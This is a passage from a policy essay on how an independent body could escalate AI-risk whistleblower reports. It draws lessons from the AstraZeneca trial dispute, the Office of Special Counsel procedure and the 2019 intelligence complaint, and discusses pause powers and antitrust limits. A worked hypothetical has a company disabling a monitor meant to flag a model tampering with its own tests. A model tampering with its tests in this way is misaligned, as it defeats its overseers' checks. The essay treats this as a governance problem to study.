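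Health officials then made the dispute public overnight. The NIH's statement, reprinted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, contained no numbers. In it, the NIH said that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information" and urged the company to publish up-to-date figures quickly. The board's much harsher letter leaked to two newspapers within hours. AstraZeneca promised full results within 48 hours, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*.

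The company's staff reviewed 49 more cases in two days, which Bloomberg Businessweek says normally takes weeks, and announced an updated figure of 76%. BioWorld thought the board's concern was misplaced because the new figure's range of uncertainty, 68% to 82%, included the original 79%. The trial's main analysis, published later in *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* (Sobieszczyk, Maaske and colleagues, 2022), gave 74.0%, with a range of 65.3% to 80.5%.

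The board had complained that the company published the more flattering of two available figures, not that the vaccine failed. BioWorld is right that the change was small, but the published figure did fall.

It is harder to say whether this justified a public rebuke. The rebuke got the newer result out fast, but a telephone call might have done the same. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that issued the statement, said the next morning that the vaccine was very likely a very good one and that the row could only cast doubt on it. If the row led some people to refuse a good vaccine, people may have died as a result, although that would be very hard to measure.

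A recipient body should therefore call the company before it says anything publicly, and make clear how serious the disagreement is. Readers could not tell from the NIH statement alone whether the dispute was about four percentage points or fraud.

### How the Office of Special Counsel forces an answer

The US Office of Special Counsel can't order a federal agency to fix a danger that an employee has disclosed. It can make the head of the agency investigate and reply. Under section 1213 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the procedure runs as follows:

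1. The office has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure reveals serious wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
2. If there is, the office sends the information to the agency head, who must investigate and report within 60 days, unless the office agrees in writing to wait longer.
3. The agency head must personally review and sign the report, which has to describe the investigation, the evidence, any apparent violations and what the agency has done or will do about them.
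4. The whistleblower usually gets a copy and has 15 days to comment.
5. The office decides whether the findings appear reasonable and can ask for a further report. It then sends the agency's report, the whistleblower's comments and its own to the President and the relevant committees of Congress.

If an agency doesn't reply, the office must send the original disclosure to the President and Congress, with a note that the agency failed to report. This means an agency can't keep a disclosure from them by ignoring it.

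The office may also name a whistleblower without consent if it decides that an imminent danger to public health or safety makes this necessary. This rule would suit AI less well, because a body receiving AI risk concerns would deal with imminent dangers all the time and the exception could easily become normal practice. The body should promise to report such dangers without ever naming the whistleblower.

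Agencies often confirm at least part of the allegations, even though they are investigating themselves. According to the office's annual report for fiscal year 2025, it sent 49 agency reports to the President and Congress, and the agencies had confirmed at least part of the allegations in 30 of them. Over four years, the figure was 153 out of 236, or 65%. In one case, staff of the federal mine safety agency disclosed that it had falsely labelled active mines in the Pacific territories as abandoned, which let it skip mandatory inspections. The agency investigated and confirmed the allegation.

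These numbers make the system look somewhat better than it is. A disclosure counts as partly confirmed even if the agency admits a small fault and denies a large one. The office also refers very few disclosures (about 1% in 2025), so agencies were answering only the strongest.

The 60-day limit also seems weak. From 2022 to 2025 the office made 97 referrals but forwarded 236 reports. If each referral leads to one report, at least 139 of those reports answered referrals from before that period. Cases evidently take a long time, either at the agencies or during the office's own review. A recipient body could allow one short extension at most.

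### The intelligence complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019 a US intelligence employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The employee alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to pursue investigations that could help Trump's re-election. The law gave Atkinson 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible and of "urgent concern". If he decided it was, the director of national intelligence had seven more days to share it with the intelligence committees in Congress (Fortune, 2019).

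Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible and forwarded it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire asked White House lawyers and then the Justice Department for guidance. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, officials suggested that executive privilege, the President's right to keep some communications from Congress, might cover the complaint, but nobody made a definitive ruling.

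The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, answered on 3 September in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). It concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" and that Maguire therefore had no duty to send it to Congress. The legal definition covers problems with an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and a president's telephone call to a foreign leader was not one. In a letter that October, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) defended this reading by pointing out that Congress had not defined the President as part of the intelligence community.

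Atkinson disagreed with the ruling but considered himself bound by it. On 9 September he told the committees that a complaint existed. The House committee had not known about it until then, according to CBS News' *What to know about the mysterious whistleblower complaint involving Trump*. In a second letter, on 17 September, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) reported an impasse. He had asked Maguire for permission to reveal only the general subject of the complaint, and Maguire had not given it.

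He also warned that the complainant might have lost their legal protection despite using the official procedure in good faith. If the complaint was not an "urgent concern", the law might not forbid retaliation for making it. Maguire had offered a personal assurance instead, which no court could enforce.

Congress had the complaint by 26 September, more than three weeks after the seven-day deadline. Maguire testified that day that he had not been stonewalling. He said he could share everything only after Trump declassified the record of the call and waived privilege over it, The Washington Times (2019) reported. The full release had therefore depended on the person the complaint accused. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

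Too much depended on one definition, even though the Justice Department's reading of it is not absurd. The definition determined whether Congress would see the complaint, whether Atkinson could name its subject and whether the law protected the person who wrote it. The complaint reached Congress because a separate clause required Atkinson to tell the committees about any unresolved dispute with the director. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2019), Adam Schiff, said that without Atkinson's action the committee might never have known of the complaint.

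People still argue about the complainant's motives. The Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* draws on records the government released later. Motives might affect how much weight a complaint deserves, but they are a poor reason to withhold it from the people responsible for assessing it.

A recipient body needs its own version of the clause that saved the complaint, so that it can announce, without permission from the developer, a regulator or a government lawyer, that a finding exists. Insiders should be protected from the moment they report in good faith, even if their concern is later found to fall outside the rules.

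### An escalation ladder

For an urgent concern, the body could use these steps:

| Step | Who hears | What the body asks for | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The company's safety staff | Facts and records | 3 days |
| Finding | The company's independent directors | A signed decision, with reasons | 5 days |
| Confidential notice | A regulator | A decision on whether to act | 7 days |
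| Public statement | Everyone | Nothing further | None |

For less urgent concerns, the body could allow several weeks at each step.

If a recipient misses a deadline, the concern should move up automatically, as it does at the Office of Special Counsel. If the recipient replies and refuses, the members must decide whether they are sure enough to go further. They might ask questions when the chance of a grave danger exceeds 5%, send a finding at 50%, and require 75% before telling anyone outside the company. At each step more people learn something about the concern, so the intake officer should again count how many people could be its source and ask the insider for consent.

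Suppose an engineer contacts the body on day 1. Their company is training a new model by reinforcement learning. The company's published safety framework requires a monitoring system to flag any attempt by the model to tamper with its own tests, but managers switched the system off nine days ago because it slowed the training. The run will finish on day 35, when staff will start using the model internally. About 60 people can see that the monitor is off.

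The reviewers flag the report on day 2. Using the invented figures from earlier, that puts the chance of a grave danger at 22%, which is enough to justify asking questions. On day 3 the body asks for the monitoring logs of all the company's current runs, so that the request doesn't reveal which run the report is about.

On day 6 the company replies that monitoring is "in place" and sends no logs. Suppose a company with nothing to hide would withhold the logs one time in five, and a company with a real problem four times in five. The reply multiplies the odds of a grave danger by four, which raises its probability to 53%.

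The body sends its finding to the independent directors on day 7. It recommends that the company pause the run, switch the monitor back on and check the unmonitored records before continuing. The finding should include these conditions for restarting, because a company that doesn't know how to end a pause has less reason to begin one. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, before training could resume. For a gap in monitoring, it might be enough to check the records and find no problems.

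On day 10 a second engineer, who doesn't know the first, reports the same thing, and the reviewers flag that report too. The chance rises to 91%. On day 12 the directors reply that management considers the risk low, and the run continues.

On day 13 the body notifies the California Attorney General. Because the company seems to have broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, the intake officer can lawfully pass on confidential details. By day 20 the Attorney General has acknowledged the notice but done nothing. The body warns the company on day 21 and publishes a short statement on day 22, with 13 days left:

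> We have advised this company to pause a training run until it restores a safeguard. It has declined. We cannot publish the evidence.

The body was lucky in this example. Without the second engineer, it would have stayed at 53% and could not have taken the concern beyond the directors unless it found other evidence. If the company's framework had not required monitoring, the body might have had no lawful way to give a regulator the details.

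### Checking that the run has stopped

If the directors do agree to pause, Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical process of pausing a single run uncomplicated, though getting the permissions would take time. It is harder to prove that the run has stopped, because a company could resume it days later from a saved copy under a different project name. The recommendation should therefore cover any further training of any saved version of the model.

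A data centre's operator could see electricity use fall when the run stops, but the company might reasonably give the idle chips other work, and then the use would hardly change. An embedded assessor could check much more reliably using records of what each chip is running, if the agreed scope included them. The company could also have a senior officer sign a statement that the run has stopped, which takes almost no effort and would make lying riskier for that officer.

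The company's own staff may be the best check on whether it keeps its promise to pause, since it would be hard to hide a large training run from the people who operate it. But staff can't report a broken promise if they never knew about it, so the body should ask the company to tell the whole team about the pause and the conditions for ending it.

### What a public statement gives away

A trial committee can conceal what it knows by issuing the same standard sentence each time, but a recipient body has to change its message when it makes a public statement. Leaving out the company's name may not keep the company anonymous. If the body announces that one of six developers has rejected a recommendation, the other five can truthfully deny it, and they have good reason to do so quickly because their customers and investors will ask. Readers could then identify the sixth as the only one that had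 said nothing.

The body could make developers promise not to confirm or deny such statements, but an executive under pressure from reporters may not keep that promise for long. It is safer to assume that the public will identify the company within a day and to name it from the start, which also keeps suspicion off the other five companies.

If the body publishes "no unresolved recommendations" every quarter and then skips a quarter, its silence will reveal that a recommendation is unresolved. It should instead publish, on a fixed schedule, how many findings it sent and how many received an answer on time, combined across all developers. If the body sends several findings a year, these numbers can rise without pointing to one company. If it sends only one, even a combined quarterly number could help identify the company, so it should publish yearly totals.

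The confidential steps can leak too, as the AstraZeneca letter did. The body should write every finding as if a newspaper might print it, and keep anything that would identify a source in a separate file.

### When the regulator does nothing

A regulator may do nothing because it disagrees, lacks the power to act, or has been told not to act. In the example, the Attorney General could seek a penalty but could not stop the run. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it gives no agency the power to enforce a recommendation either.

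Officials may face political pressure. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and that his administration last year put a hold on funding for the council they belong to. An official who can lose their job for forwarding an unwelcome complaint may well decide that it doesn't meet the definition.

The body should therefore choose a second recipient in advance, preferably one that answers to different people. If a state attorney general doesn't decide within seven days, the notice could go to a federal agency or a congressional committee, or to the EU's AI Office if the conduct might breach the AI Act. The body would have to check that the law allows each disclosure.

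If every regulator stays silent, the body can still make its public statement. The statement should say when the body notified a regulator, unless that would endanger an investigation. Officials don't like to explain why they ignored a warning, and a published date would make it harder for them to avoid doing so.

### One recommendation to several rivals

Suppose insiders at three developers report the same fault, and the body advises all three to pause. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and an agreement to delay new models could violate it.

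On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

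The claim looks difficult to prove from public statements alone, since people who say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything. A recipient body could provide better evidence for such a lawsuit, because the developers would have jointly paid for an organisation that privately told several of them to stop at the same time.

A good motive would not be a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

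The body can reduce the risk by writing to each developer separately, about that developer's own conduct, and asking for a specific repair instead of a general slowdown. Each developer should decide alone and record its reasons. Above all, the body must never carry messages between developers. If one offers to pause on condition that its rivals do, and the body passes this on, it has helped them make the kind of agreement the law forbids.

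Unfortunately, each developer most wants to know whether its rivals will pause too. A regulator's order would solve this problem, because three companies that each obey the law have not made a deal with one another. Without an order, the body could describe its procedure to the Justice Department, which will sometimes say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems sufficient for a body that asks for individual repairs, but probably not for one that wants the whole industry to stop.

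### Should anyone have the power to stop a developer?

Critics of letting the body stop projects can point out that it would often be wrong. If it acted whenever it was at least 75% sure, up to a quarter of its interventions could be unnecessary. A malicious insider might also invent a danger to sabotage a project.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers the risk of sabotage in her government project, would let any member of its technical staff halt a training run immediately. That person would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota's production workers can similarly stop the line by pulling a cord. A regulator could also require more evidence for longer pauses, allowing a 72-hour pause on modest evidence but requiring much stronger evidence for a month-long one.

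Keeping pauses short limits the damage from a mistake. A company can save a model partway through training and resume later, whereas a clinical trial that stops may never recover. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each. Three idle days would cost about $22 million, or less if the chips could be used for something else. A false alarm would be expensive, but a developer that can afford such a run can absorb the loss.

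Delay also hurts people the model would have helped, for example if it could speed up medical research. This is a strong objection to a six-month ban on release, though a weak one to a three-day pause in training. Anyone who orders a long stop should have to estimate how much the delay will harm the public, and review the order every few weeks.

The most serious objection to letting the body stop a developer is that this would help less careful rivals. Careful developers would be the first to accept the body, and it would hear most from their staff, who would feel safer speaking up. It might therefore slow down the most careful companies and let others overtake them. Developers already take this risk into account. Hastings-Woodhouse notes, for example, that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

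The objection is weak for small repairs. If a company falls behind because it spent a week fixing its monitoring, its lead was already small. The objection is largely right about a long pause, and a body that relied on contracts could not resolve it. Only a regulator with authority over every developer in the country could, and foreign developers would still be free to continue.

Governments could also misuse the power to stop a developer. The Commerce Department's 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that the US government can already do this at its discretion. A statute could make that power safer by requiring published criteria, a written finding from independent experts and a quick appeal to a court. The recipient body could supply that finding but should not be able to issue the order, because people who have spent weeks building a case against a company are badly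 placed to judge whether it is strong enough.
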